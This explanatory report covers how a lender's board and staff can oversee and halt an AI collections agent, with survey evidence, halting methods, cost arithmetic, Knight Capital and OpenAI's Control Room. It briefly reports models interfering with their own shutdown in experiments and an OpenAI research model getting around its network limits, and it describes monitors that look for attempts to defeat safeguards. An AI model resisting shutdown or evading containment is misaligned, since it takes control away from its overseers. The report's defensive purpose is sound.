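Apart from the word "promptly", most of this is routine summarising, which is necessary because directors can't read 200,000 log entries. But the most useful fact for the directors was that the agent ran for ten hours before anyone stopped it, and the incident log omitted this because the form had no field for it.

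Standard board metrics might not have revealed the January fault. PwC's sample metrics include the number of significant AI incidents that reached senior leadership and the share of significant problems that managers fixed on time. The fault would appear in neither, because it was graded too low to count as significant. The lender could make it harder to play down problems in the report by giving the worst hour alongside the average and listing how long the system took to stop in every halt, whatever the halt's grade.

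The engineer who graded the fault probably won't be at the board meeting to explain it. In an autumn 2025 survey of 524 senior executives at public companies, only 10% said they attended every board meeting (Morrison, 2026, *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness*). PwC suggests that the head of technology and the head of the business unit present together, which would at least let directors hear whether their accounts agree. Internal audit staff could also compare the incident log with the committee paper and tell the committee directly about any difference.

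Even a perfect report would come too late for the directors to stop the agent themselves. The committee learned of the January fault fifteen weeks after it happened. An emergency call might bring the directors together in three hours, but by then another 1,200 borrowers would have received the wrong terms.

The board therefore has to decide in advance, by setting a rule that other people or the software can apply. The lender's rule might be that the agent halts once 50 offers in an hour break policy, and that nobody needs a director's permission to halt it. In January the agent would have reached that limit in under eight minutes. The rule could also require managers to tell the audit committee's chair about any halt within a day. PwC advises boards to have clear triggers for escalating AI incidents so that they hear of major ones early. At its quarterly meeting, the committee can then review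 whether 50 was the right number and whether staff followed the rule.

### What surveys show about boards

In 2025, about 40% of the largest American companies disclosed that at least one board committee, usually the audit committee, was responsible for AI, up from 11% in 2024. According to Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, Niemann's figures come from voluntary statements in the filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies up to 31 July 2025.

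These figures measure what companies disclosed. A committee could have overseen AI throughout 2024 without the company mentioning it, and another company could have added a sentence about oversight in 2025 without its directors doing anything differently. Some of the increase probably reflects changes in how companies wrote their disclosures.

Most of the other surveys of directors and executives come from organisations with something to sell them. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* and PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) come from firms that advise companies. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey by IBM, which sells software for governing AI. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) comes from the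 National Association of Corporate Directors, which sells training and membership.

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | July 2025; directors of public companies | Does the full board set aside agenda time for AI? | More than 62% yes |
| Protiviti | March 2026; board members and executives worldwide | Is AI on the agenda at every board meeting? | 26% yes |
| Grant Thornton | 2026; 950 business leaders | Has the board had AI briefings, set expectations for AI policy and made AI part of its regular oversight? | 11% all three |
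| PwC | September 2026; about 600 directors of US public companies | Which skills, up to three, does the board need to strengthen? | 71% chose AI |
| IBM, as reported by Gibson | October 2026; over 3,200 executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East | Has the company formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level? | 98% yes, including 26% with an AI committee |

IBM's 98% and Grant Thornton's 11% figures could both be right, because a board can assign responsibility for AI in one line of a charter, whereas Grant Thornton counted only boards that had done three separate things.

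IBM also found that 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, and that 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy or framework in response. The 80% could include incidents that reached the chief technology officer but no director. When asked what they would need to manage more autonomous agents by 2027, 29% of the executives chose the ability to halt all agents immediately. This figure does not show how many of them already had that ability and had tried it.

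Protiviti and Grant Thornton both report that companies with attentive boards do better with AI. In Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), 63% of organisations with high returns from AI had AI on the agenda at every board meeting, against 13% of those with low returns. Grant Thornton found that 26% of companies with strong board oversight had fully integrated AI agents into their operations, compared with 9% of its whole sample.

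A company that earns a lot from AI has more reason to discuss it in the boardroom, so its success may have come before the board's attention. A firm that advises boards has an interest in concluding that board attention produces success. A company that integrates agents quickly may still be unable to stop them.

### Whether committee structure changes results

AI committees are too new for long-term studies of their effects. The closest peer-reviewed evidence concerns risk committees at American banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. Researchers could then compare banks that already complied with banks that had to change.

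Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either requirement affected how risky banks were. Using data from 2005 to 2018, they compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. They also tested the committee rule by comparing banks above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks below it. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's daily share returns varied, and they checked it against four others, including bad loans.

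*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises 120 versions of its analysis. Having a risk committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. At the usual statistical threshold, chance alone would produce about as many favourable results.

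*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no fall in risk at banks that set up a risk committee because the law required it. Banks that had chosen to set one up before the law were less exposed to extreme losses, although their share prices moved more from day to day. Those whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad assets and better returns for the risk they took.

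That could mean that expert committees work, but a board that worries about risk will probably both recruit experts and lend more carefully. The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. Based on the chairs' accounts of their own committees, the researchers concluded that the committees actively monitored managers, though regulatory tasks took up much of their time.

Both studies measure the risk of whole banks, not of a single AI agent. A committee could make the lender much better at halting its agent without visibly affecting the share price. The lender's total risk might even rise, because a board that trusts its controls may reasonably let the agent handle larger loans. Still, the results give the lender's directors little reason to expect much from naming a committee if nothing else changes. The members' knowledge and the time they have look more promising,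 though the evidence for them is weaker.

### Whether directors know enough about AI

Many directors think their boards don't know enough about AI. In PwC's survey, 71% wanted stronger AI skills on their board, and 70% of the audit committee members in Deloitte's 2026 survey named technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed. "The knowledge gap is significant," Beena Ammanath of Deloitte's AI institute told Bloomberg Government in *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026).

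The objection is that such directors can't oversee AI usefully, because they can't tell whether a confident answer is a good one. For example, a director who hears that the agent has a kill switch may not think to ask whether it also stops messages already waiting to be sent.

Advisers to boards usually say that directors need to understand what AI can do and how to govern it, but don't need to be able to build it. Grant Thornton writes that they need neither a computer science degree nor coding experience, and PwC asks for "sufficient fluency". This advice is more convincing for stopping a system than for most other questions about AI. A director would need technical help to judge whether the agent assesses borrowers fairly, but anyone can understand that staff ordered a halt at 10.00 and the last message went out at 10.04, and anyone could have asked in April how long the January incident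 had lasted.

The reply is weaker when the test is poor. If staff tried the switch on a quiet afternoon, with no messages waiting, they might also record four minutes, and a director would have to know enough to ask what the test left out.

Boards can recruit a director who understands AI. Of the 80 large companies in EY's review, 35% said that at least one director had AI expertise. Niemann found that directors' AI experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics, and that most companies that updated their directors' biographies had added AI experience for people already on the board. In PwC's survey, 27% of directors called specialised expertise very important in their next board candidate, compared with 81% for fitting in with the board's culture. Having only one expert on the board can also lead the other directors to stop asking questions.

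Boards can instead train their current directors or bring in outside specialists, and Ammanath suggests both. An independent engineer who reviewed the stop tests for the audit committee twice a year would probably help the lender more than a new director with a certificate.

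## How a running system is halted and how long it takes

An independent engineer reviewing the lender's stop tests would probably first ask for a list of the agent's parts. The directors' risk report lists the agent as a single item, but it consists of programs, permissions and pending tasks on the computers of at least three companies, and halting one part can leave the others active.

### The parts of a deployed agent

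For example, a borrower writes on a Sunday that she can't pay until the end of March. The supplier's software sends her message to the language model with standing instructions about which plans the lender allows. The model outputs a reply to her and a request to use the tool that moves due dates. The software passes the request to the lender's loan system with a credential, a digital key showing that the agent has permission. The loan system changes the date, and a confirmation joins a queue of messages to be sent at eight the next morning.

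Seven parts of the agent matter for a halt:

- **The model** produces text, including requests to use tools. At the lender, it runs on the computers of a third company.
- **The instructions** set out the agent's task and limits, such as the longest extension it may offer.
- **The credentials** let the agent into other systems.
- **The tools** are the programs through which it looks up accounts, sends messages and changes plans.
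- **Queued jobs** are tasks that the agent has already handed over for later, like Monday's confirmations.
- **Helper agents** are further agents that the main one starts for part of the work, such as checking a borrower's income.
- **The connected systems**, including the loan ledger and the email service, carry out the actions.

The model can't change a loan by itself. Software must first pass the model's text to a tool, and a connected system must accept the credential, so engineers can interrupt the process at several points. The closer to the connected systems they intervene, the less they need to know about the fault. For example, a block on the loan ledger works equally well whether the supplier has changed the instructions, the model or a tool.

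Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, so the controls that halt an agent should be somewhere the agent has no permission to change them.

### What each way of halting leaves running

| Way of halting | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the feature | New conversations on the lender's website and app | Open conversations, scheduled messages, queued jobs |
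| Withdrawing credentials | New logins to the systems that accept them | Sessions already open, helper agents with other credentials |
| Blocking tools | The actions that those tools perform | The model's replies, other tools, queued jobs |
| Stopping the process | The program that runs the agent | Queued jobs, helper agents on other machines, copies that restart automatically |
| Restoring an earlier version | Behaviour that the new version introduced | The agent itself, with any older faults |

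Switching off the feature is the easiest of these and probably the most misleading. Product teams often have a setting that hides a feature from customers, and it would remove the lender's chat window within seconds. A manager who checked the website would then think the agent was off, but the agent also writes to borrowers who have never opened the window, on a schedule that the setting may not affect.

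Withdrawing credentials has a wider effect, but it can take longer than people expect. Many systems accept a long-lasting key once and issue a temporary pass in return. If the pass lasts an hour and the loan system doesn't check it again in that time, the agent can keep changing loans for up to an hour after the lender cancels the key. Engineers may also hesitate to cancel a key that other software shares. If the agent logs in with the same account as the program that collects direct debits, the lender can't lock out one without the other. The lender can avoid this problem cheaply by giving the agent its own account before anything goes wrong.

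The effect of blocking a tool depends on where the block is. The supplier could remove the tool from the main model's list so that the model stops calling it, but a helper agent with a separate list would still have it. The lender could instead set the loan system to reject every change from the agent's account. This covers the main agent, its helpers and any job that uses the same account, and the lender can do it without waiting for the supplier. The lender would also need to block outgoing messages so that the agent could not keep promising new plans.

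Stopping the process means ending the program that runs the agent. Software that keeps business services available often restarts a program that has ended, because a deliberate halt looks the same as a crash, so an engineer has to switch off the automatic restart too. The lender's engineers may not be able to do either, since the program runs on the supplier's machines.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent is a repair that people sometimes mistake for a halt. The agent keeps acting before, during and after the change. The earlier version is also safe only if every system it works with still behaves as it did. For example, last month's version might not recognise a code that the loan system began using this month.

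The lender would do best to start by blocking the agent's account at the loan ledger and the message service and holding the queue. It could then withdraw the credentials and ask the supplier to stop the processes. Restoring an earlier version can wait until the engineers know what went wrong.

### Queued jobs and helper agents

A queue lets work go ahead without the program that requested it. This is useful when the program crashes, but it also means that halting the program doesn't cancel the queued work.

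People who share large research computers submit their jobs to a scheduling program, which runs each job when a machine is free. A CMC-AAU user guide for a university computing cluster warns that the usual keystroke for stopping a program does not work on a job submitted this way. The user has to look up the job's number and cancel it with a separate scheduler command. Another command keeps a waiting job from starting, and another releases it later.

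If the lender halts its agent at 7 a.m. with 300 confirmations queued for 8 a.m., all 300 borrowers will still receive them unless someone also holds the queue. Holding the confirmations is better than deleting them here, because most may be correct and staff can release those after checking them.

Helper agents can keep running after the main agent stops for a similar reason. Each may run as a separate process, perhaps on another machine, with its own task and credentials. The helpers receive no signal that the main agent has stopped unless the designers have provided one. A helper working through 500 income checks will finish them, and it will also change plans if it has permission to.

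Software can handle this by tracking which jobs belong together. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a Norwegian guide to running chemistry software on shared computers, describes a command that ends a main job and its subjobs and removes them from the queue. The same program can list the subjobs, so a user can see what is still running. A company with AI agents needs an equivalent record of every helper, the agent that started it and the credentials it holds.

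That record will be incomplete if a helper starts helpers of its own and nobody logs them. Permission that expires guards against this. If each helper has to renew its permission every five minutes, and halting the main agent blocks renewal, even a helper missing from the record will lose access within five minutes. It could still do some damage in that time, but the lender would know in advance how long its access could last.

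### Completed actions and the need for logs

Halting the agent, by any method, does not reverse what it has already done. The lender can restore a due date if it knows the old one. If a borrower has already paid an instalment under the wrong plan, staff also have to recalculate the balance and perhaps refund money.

To do any of this, staff need logs, the records that software keeps of what it did and when. For each action, the lender's log should give the time, the loan, the terms before and after, the credential used, and the version of the model and instructions in use. The lender may be unable to reverse a change if the log omits the old terms, and it needs the version to separate the loans that the faulty update affected from thousands of others that the agent changed correctly that week.

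Stopping the agent in a hurry can destroy this evidence. Some of it may exist only in the running program's memory and be lost when the program ends. Deleting the agent's account could also delete its history. The software in Sigma2's guide can stop a job immediately and either recover its output files or abandon them. An engineer under pressure could easily pick the wrong option, so the lender's written procedure should specify which to use.

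The lender should also copy the logs continuously to a place where neither the agent nor its supplier can alter them. Records from the connected systems are a useful check on the agent's logs. If the agent's log lists 3,900 changed loans and the ledger lists 4,000, a helper or a queued job probably changed the other 100.

Logs also show when the fault began. The person who reports an incident usually knows when staff noticed the fault, which may be hours after it started. If the company measures its response time from when staff noticed, the response will look faster than it was.

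### What each minute costs

Time to stop is the time from the start of a fault to the last harmful action. It consists of the time taken to detect the fault, to decide on a halt and to carry it out. For a system that makes mistakes at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the harm:

Harm = wrong actions per hour × (detection time + decision time + halting time) × cost per wrong action

Suppose the lender's agent takes 1,200 actions an hour on a busy afternoon, counting messages and plan changes. A fault makes 10% of them wrong, or 120 an hour. Each wrong action costs $200 on average in lost interest, staff time and compensation. Staff need two hours to notice the fault, 30 minutes to decide to halt the agent and 15 minutes to halt it. In those two and three-quarter hours the agent takes 330 wrong actions, which cost the lender $66,000.

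| Change | Time to stop | Wrong actions | Harm | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 45 min | 330 | $66,000 | |
| Halt in 1 minute instead of 15 | 2 h 31 min | 302 | $60,400 | $5,600 |
| Decide in 5 minutes instead of 30 | 2 h 20 min | 280 | $56,000 | $10,000 |
| Detect in 30 minutes instead of 2 hours | 1 h 15 min | 150 | $30,000 | $36,000 |

Each minute of delay costs the lender $400 at every stage. A supplier's one-second halt would shorten only the shortest stage. Even an instant kill switch would save only $6,000, because most of the delay comes before anyone uses it.

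January's overnight fault was worse because the agent made 400 wrong offers an hour for ten hours. At the same $200 each, those 4,000 offers would cost $800,000. The monitoring tool sent an alert after 40 minutes, but it went unread. If the engineer on duty had halted the agent within 15 minutes of the alert, the agent would have made about 370 wrong offers, costing roughly $73,000.

Stopping a system can take longer than detecting the problem. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got around the limits on its internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, nearly nine-tenths of the total delay, until someone stopped it by hand.

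The halting time in the formula should therefore allow for the chance that the switch fails. If the lender buys a switch that normally halts the agent in one minute but fails one time in ten, and staff then need two and a half hours to halt it another way, the average halting time is about 16 minutes. That is slightly longer than the lender's old 15-minute procedure took, assuming that procedure always worked.

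Actions that run after the halt also add to the loss. If 280 actions are still in the queue when the agent stops and 10% of them are wrong, the errors will cost the lender $5,600, which would cancel the whole benefit of a one-minute halt.

The formula suits faults that produce many small errors of similar size. It works poorly when one action can do most of the damage, such as sending the lender's entire customer file to a stranger. Even the fastest realistic stop would help little in that case, and the lender would do better to deny the agent access to the file. The formula also leaves out the value of the useful work that the agent would have done while it was off.

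### Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a company failing to stop its own software is Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a program Knight used to send orders to the market malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The program contained no AI, but anyone running an AI agent would recognize the trouble Knight had in stopping it. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

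Knight was preparing to join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the days before it opened, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg, so when marked orders reached the eighth server, the old function started.

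Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere without testing Power Peg again, so the function would no longer stop when an order was complete. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had a chance to detect the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

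When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could see that something was wrong but could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

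Knight then lost time deciding what to do, because it had no procedure for halting the order program when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff looked for the cause while the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also had Power Peg, and the incoming orders still carried the marker, so more of them now set off the old function.

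This restored an earlier version, which made things worse because the rest of the system had changed. The staff's guess was reasonable, since the trouble had started the day the new code came into use. If they had disconnected the program first, a wrong guess would have wasted some time but caused no further trades.

When the orders stopped, Knight was left with stock positions it didn't want. It had bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. The loss on these positions took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

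The average loss was about $115 a trade, less than the $200 that the lender loses on each wrong action. The difference lay in the speed. The lender's faulty agent takes two wrong actions a minute, while Knight's program made nearly 90,000 trades a minute and lost more than $10 million in that time. At that rate, a sensible meeting about whether to disconnect would have cost more than most companies earn in a year. Only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. (The average is only a rough guide, because the loss also depended on how prices moved and how Knight got rid of the shares.)

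Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a set level. The company had also reviewed its controls in 2011 to comply with a new rule on market access. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly kept using test data, and Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

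If a Knight director had asked in early 2012 whether the company had automatic stops and whether staff had reviewed its controls, the truthful answer to both could have been yes. It would have been more useful to ask which systems could send orders without passing through an automatic stop.

In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the market access rule. One of the SEC's main criticisms was that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market. The lender's equivalent would be a check at the loan ledger and the message service that compares each action the agent is about to take with what the lender allows.

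### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room, a more recent system announced in November 2026, instead places a check between a running job and the model it depends on. It tracks jobs that use OpenAI's models for research, including training, testing and data processing, and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

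A job that uses a model has to keep requesting output from it, and Control Room stops the job by having those requests refused. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores recent permissions instead of rechecking them each time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. The lender's loan system has the same weakness if it accepts an hour-long pass without rechecking it.

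Engineers do not have to find and end every process for this to work, because a helper agent can't plan its next step without output from the model. But a command that an agent has already sent to another system may still run. At the lender, a similar control would stop the agent but leave the 8 a.m. messages in the queue.

OpenAI also built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself breaks down. 凤凰网 reports that the same happens if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Jobs can't resume until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. If the system failed open instead, a fault or an intruder that disabled it would leave jobs running without supervision.

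If a system is designed to fail closed, every breakdown of the switch interrupts its work. That is fairly easy to accept in research, where an interruption mainly wastes time and computing power. A hospital that used an agent to pass on urgent test results might reasonably decide against this design. The lender could probably accept the interruptions if its staff could answer borrowers in the meantime.

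Control Room covers research workloads, not the products OpenAI sells to customers. Those products run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model out of service, according to 凤凰网. If the lender's supplier used an OpenAI model, the lender could not assume that anyone would halt its agent in 35 seconds. The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI itself and counts only the time after the decision to stop.

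Deciding to halt a system can take far longer than halting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's monitoring, in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These examine what the model did with its tools and look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

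If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at top priority. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Those 30 minutes of checking are about fifty times as long as the 35 seconds Control Room takes to halt a model. In the lender's afternoon fault, the checking would allow 60 wrong actions and cost $12,000, while the halt would allow about one. If the alert also took its full 30 minutes, the halt would make up only 1% of the hour between the first sign of trouble and the end of the model's output.

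The 30-minute rule is still a great improvement on what happened at Knight, where staff kept the program running while they tried to understand the problem. Under OpenAI's rule, a team that hasn't understood the problem after half an hour has to stop. However, the rule relies on people to carry it out, and it predates Control Room. According to 凤凰网, by November the monitoring system could also suspend some jobs directly, depending on how serious the risk appeared. People may therefore no longer spend 30 minutes checking in the most serious cases.

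A company can also pause a system first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on one task for a long time. OpenAI built it after the model's persistence led to unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. The monitor follows the work throughout, and OpenAI says it can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

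Pausing first cuts the decision time to almost nothing, but every false alarm interrupts the work. The lender's monitoring tool had produced a dozen false alarms by the middle of January. If each had paused the agent and staff had taken 30 minutes to clear it, the agent would have been off for six hours in two weeks, and borrowers would have waited a little longer for replies. On the night of the faulty update, the agent would have stopped at 9.40 p.m., after about 270 wrong offers instead of 4,000.

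## Who may order a stop, inside the company and at its suppliers

The engineer who left January's 9.40 p.m. alert until the morning may not have had stop authority, the right to order a system halted, which a company gives to a named person in advance. If nobody on the lender's night shift had it, waiting was safer for the engineer than halting the agent, which would have shut down another department's service because of an alert from a tool that had already raised a dozen false alarms that month.

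### What stop authority needs

Since 2013, US federal safety rules have required offshore oil and gas companies to let anyone on a platform stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Whoever receives the order must obey it immediately, and the person in charge of the job must see that the work stops safely. Work can resume only when one designated person decides that the danger has passed, and the company must record the decision in writing. Everyone must know at all times who is in charge, including when the role passes to someone else.

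These rules cover threats of death, serious injury and significant environmental harm, which justify tolerating many false alarms. The lender's agent mostly puts money at risk, so the lender may not want to let every employee shut it down completely. But most of the arrangement would suit the lender too.

The agent works all night, so someone must hold stop authority at every hour, with a deputy in case that person doesn't answer. Four people working 40 hours each would cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, so the lender would need at least five trained people. A small lender might prefer to run the agent only while somebody with stop authority is at work. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to give the people overseeing those systems the necessary authority.

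The manager authorized to stop an AI agent needs a written list of conditions that call for a halt. Otherwise, that manager may be tired and have to decide at 2 a.m. what counts as serious. The manager also needs a login that works from home, because if an engineer has to be woken for the password, the engineer in effect decides when the agent stops.

Protection from blame for ordering a stop has to cover pay as well as discipline. If a manager's bonus depends on how many repayment plans the agent agrees each month, stopping the agent over a false alarm costs the manager money, even if no discipline follows.

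A separate person should approve the restart. On an oil platform, the person in overall charge may make that decision. The lender has reason to be stricter, because the head of collections falls further behind on targets every hour the agent is off. The head of risk has less to gain from a quick restart.

Even a manager with all of this may hesitate to stop an agent if no one else can do its work. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that a kill switch has no practical value if managers won't use it for fear of stopping critical business processes.

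### What bankers say about their preparation

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) is the source of a widely repeated figure about kill switches in banks. In April 2026 the company asked 230 American banking professionals: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" They chose one of four answers:

- regulatory reporting for AI failures: 37.83%
- model kill-switch protocols: 34.35%
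- customer remediation: 15.65%
- adversarial attack preparedness: 12.17%

The first two add up to about 72%. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, wrongly presents that as the share of banks with no kill switch. A press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) also reworded the kill-switch answer, describing the 34% as people who said such protocols "aren't in place".

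The question asked people to rank their bank's weaknesses, so someone whose bank had tested every switch would still have had to choose one of the four, and someone whose bank had no switch might have chosen regulatory reporting. If everyone had answered at random, any two answers would together have drawn about 50%. The figures are also percentages of individual respondents, not of banks. Wolters Kluwer, which employs both Duffus and May, sells compliance products and services to banks and gains if they feel unprepared.

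In the survey, about a third of these bankers thought that procedures for stopping a model were their bank's weakest point in handling an AI incident, more than twice as many as chose putting things right for customers. They named collections and recovery more often than any other banking function as the area where AI was most likely to harm customers.

### Who should decide, and how fast

The lender could let software, one manager or a committee order the halt. Suppose a manager who studies an alert for 15 minutes halts the agent in 80% of real faults and 20% of false alarms. A committee of three such managers takes 90 minutes to meet and decides by majority. The table uses the January fault's rate of 400 wrong offers an hour.

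| Who decides | Decision time | Wrong offers meanwhile | Real faults halted, once detected | Halts from 12 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds | Almost none | All | 12 |
| One manager | 15 minutes | 100 | 80% | 2 or 3 |
| Committee of three | 90 minutes | 600 | 90% | 1 |

The committee judges better because two members can outvote a third who is wrong. When a fault is real, the chance that all three vote to halt is 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38%.

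But the delay outweighs this advantage. In January, a fault that nobody halted after the alert produced about 3,730 more wrong offers by morning. The single manager would let through an average of about 830 wrong offers and the committee about 930, including those from faults they would miss. The committee would do better only if it decided within about 73 minutes.

These figures overstate the committee's performance because they are based on members judging independently, whereas three managers on one call see the same screen and hear each other's opinions. Many committees also look for consensus, and if all three managers had to agree, they would order a halt in only 51% of real faults. If any one of them could order a halt, as on an oil platform, the system would be halted in 99% of real faults and 49% of false alarms. Duffus and May also warn that committees sharing this authority tend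 to stall when speed matters most.

Software is the best choice for ordering a stop where a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses smaller AI systems to check requests to its model Fable 5 for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. It deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. Another Claude model answers the blocked requests, so a false alarm is frustrating but rarely leaves the user without an answer.

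The lender could combine the three. Its software could pause offers by itself, one manager could decide whether to halt everything, and a group could discuss the restart, since a slow decision at that point no longer produces wrong offers. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the American bank deposit insurer, recommends a sequence of controls instead of a single off switch. He would first slow a system down, then restrict it, then put a person in the loop, and only then stop it completely. He points out that abruptly switching off an AI system in the middle of payments or collections can cause an incident of its own.

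### A sample rule for the lender

A written rule for the collections agent might read:

1. **Automatic pause.** The loan ledger and message service reject all actions from the agent's account, and hold its queued messages, once 50 of its offers in an hour or 200 in a day break lending policy. Nobody has to approve this.
2. **Authority to halt.** The duty manager named on the rota may halt the agent at any time on reasonable suspicion of a fault. If the duty manager doesn't answer within five minutes, the named deputy may do so.
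3. **Duty to halt.** The duty manager must halt the agent if it tells one borrower about another's loan, if its log and the ledger differ by more than 20 loans, or if it acts after a block.
4. **Other staff.** Any employee in collections or technology may pause new offers for 30 minutes and must call the duty manager at once.
5. **No blame.** The lender will not discipline anyone or reduce anyone's pay for ordering a halt or pause in good faith. Time lost to a halt does not count against collections targets.
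6. **Restart.** Only the head of risk, or a named deputy outside collections, may approve a restart. The written approval must give the cause, the repair, the test results and the plan for queued messages.
7. **Notice.** The duty manager tells the head of risk within an hour of any halt. The head of risk decides that day whether to notify regulators and borrowers, and tells the audit committee's chair within a day.

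The daily limit in the first item is meant to catch slow faults. A fault that produced 40 bad offers an hour would never reach the hourly limit, but it would reach the daily one in five hours. In January the agent broke policy only during the overnight fault, so neither limit would have caused a false alarm that month. The lender should still review both after a few months, because a new loan product could change what is normal.

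The third item removes the duty manager's discretion in the worst cases. It also protects the manager, who can point to the rule if the head of collections complains.

### What the lender can't stop at its supplier

The lender can block the agent's account in its own ledger and message service at any time. It can't switch off the supplier's software or the language model behind it, which may keep processing the lender's cases and will keep serving other companies. The lender may not see changes to the software or the model, and it can't retrieve borrowers' messages that have already reached the supplier's or the model developer's computers.

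Duffus and May point out that the power to spot a fault, report it and take the system offline often belongs to the supplier, even though the bank must answer to regulators. A named person inside the bank has no real authority over the supplier's system unless the contract grants it, and Duffus and May write that older software contracts typically don't.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) argues that standard contracts for online software fit AI agents poorly. It suggests borrowing from outsourcing contracts, which define the service, set limits and rights of oversight, and divide liability when the service fails. This approach suits the lender, which has in effect hired an outside company to write to its borrowers.

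The most important term is a right to suspend. The lender should be able to call a staffed telephone line at any hour and order the supplier to stop all work on its behalf, without first proving a breach of contract. The contract should also say how quickly the supplier must comply. If the lender still has to pay full fees while the agent is off, the duty manager has another reason to hesitate. The supplier should need the lender's approval before it restarts the agent. Otherwise, it could do so without the head of risk's signature.

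The lender also needs to hear about incidents and changes. Tucker Ellis, another law firm, recommends a short, defined deadline for reporting security incidents. Duffus and May would also require complaints that point to problems with the AI to be passed on, since borrowers may complain to the agent. Ward and Smith's *Contract Architecture* suggests requiring the supplier to tell the customer if its system becomes legally "high-risk", and giving the customer the right to end the contract if it does.

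Notice of changes is harder to get. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), by ThoughtRiver, which sells contract software, reports that suppliers resist naming their models and giving long notice. It suggests a compromise of 30 days' notice for minor changes and at least 60 days for those involving customer data or high-risk uses. The supplier would describe its AI by category, such as "natural language processing for customer support", instead of naming the model. That would help the lender little, because the description would stay the same if the supplier replaced one language model with another. The lender should ask for notice of every model change, even if the supplier won't name the new model, so that it can retest the agent.

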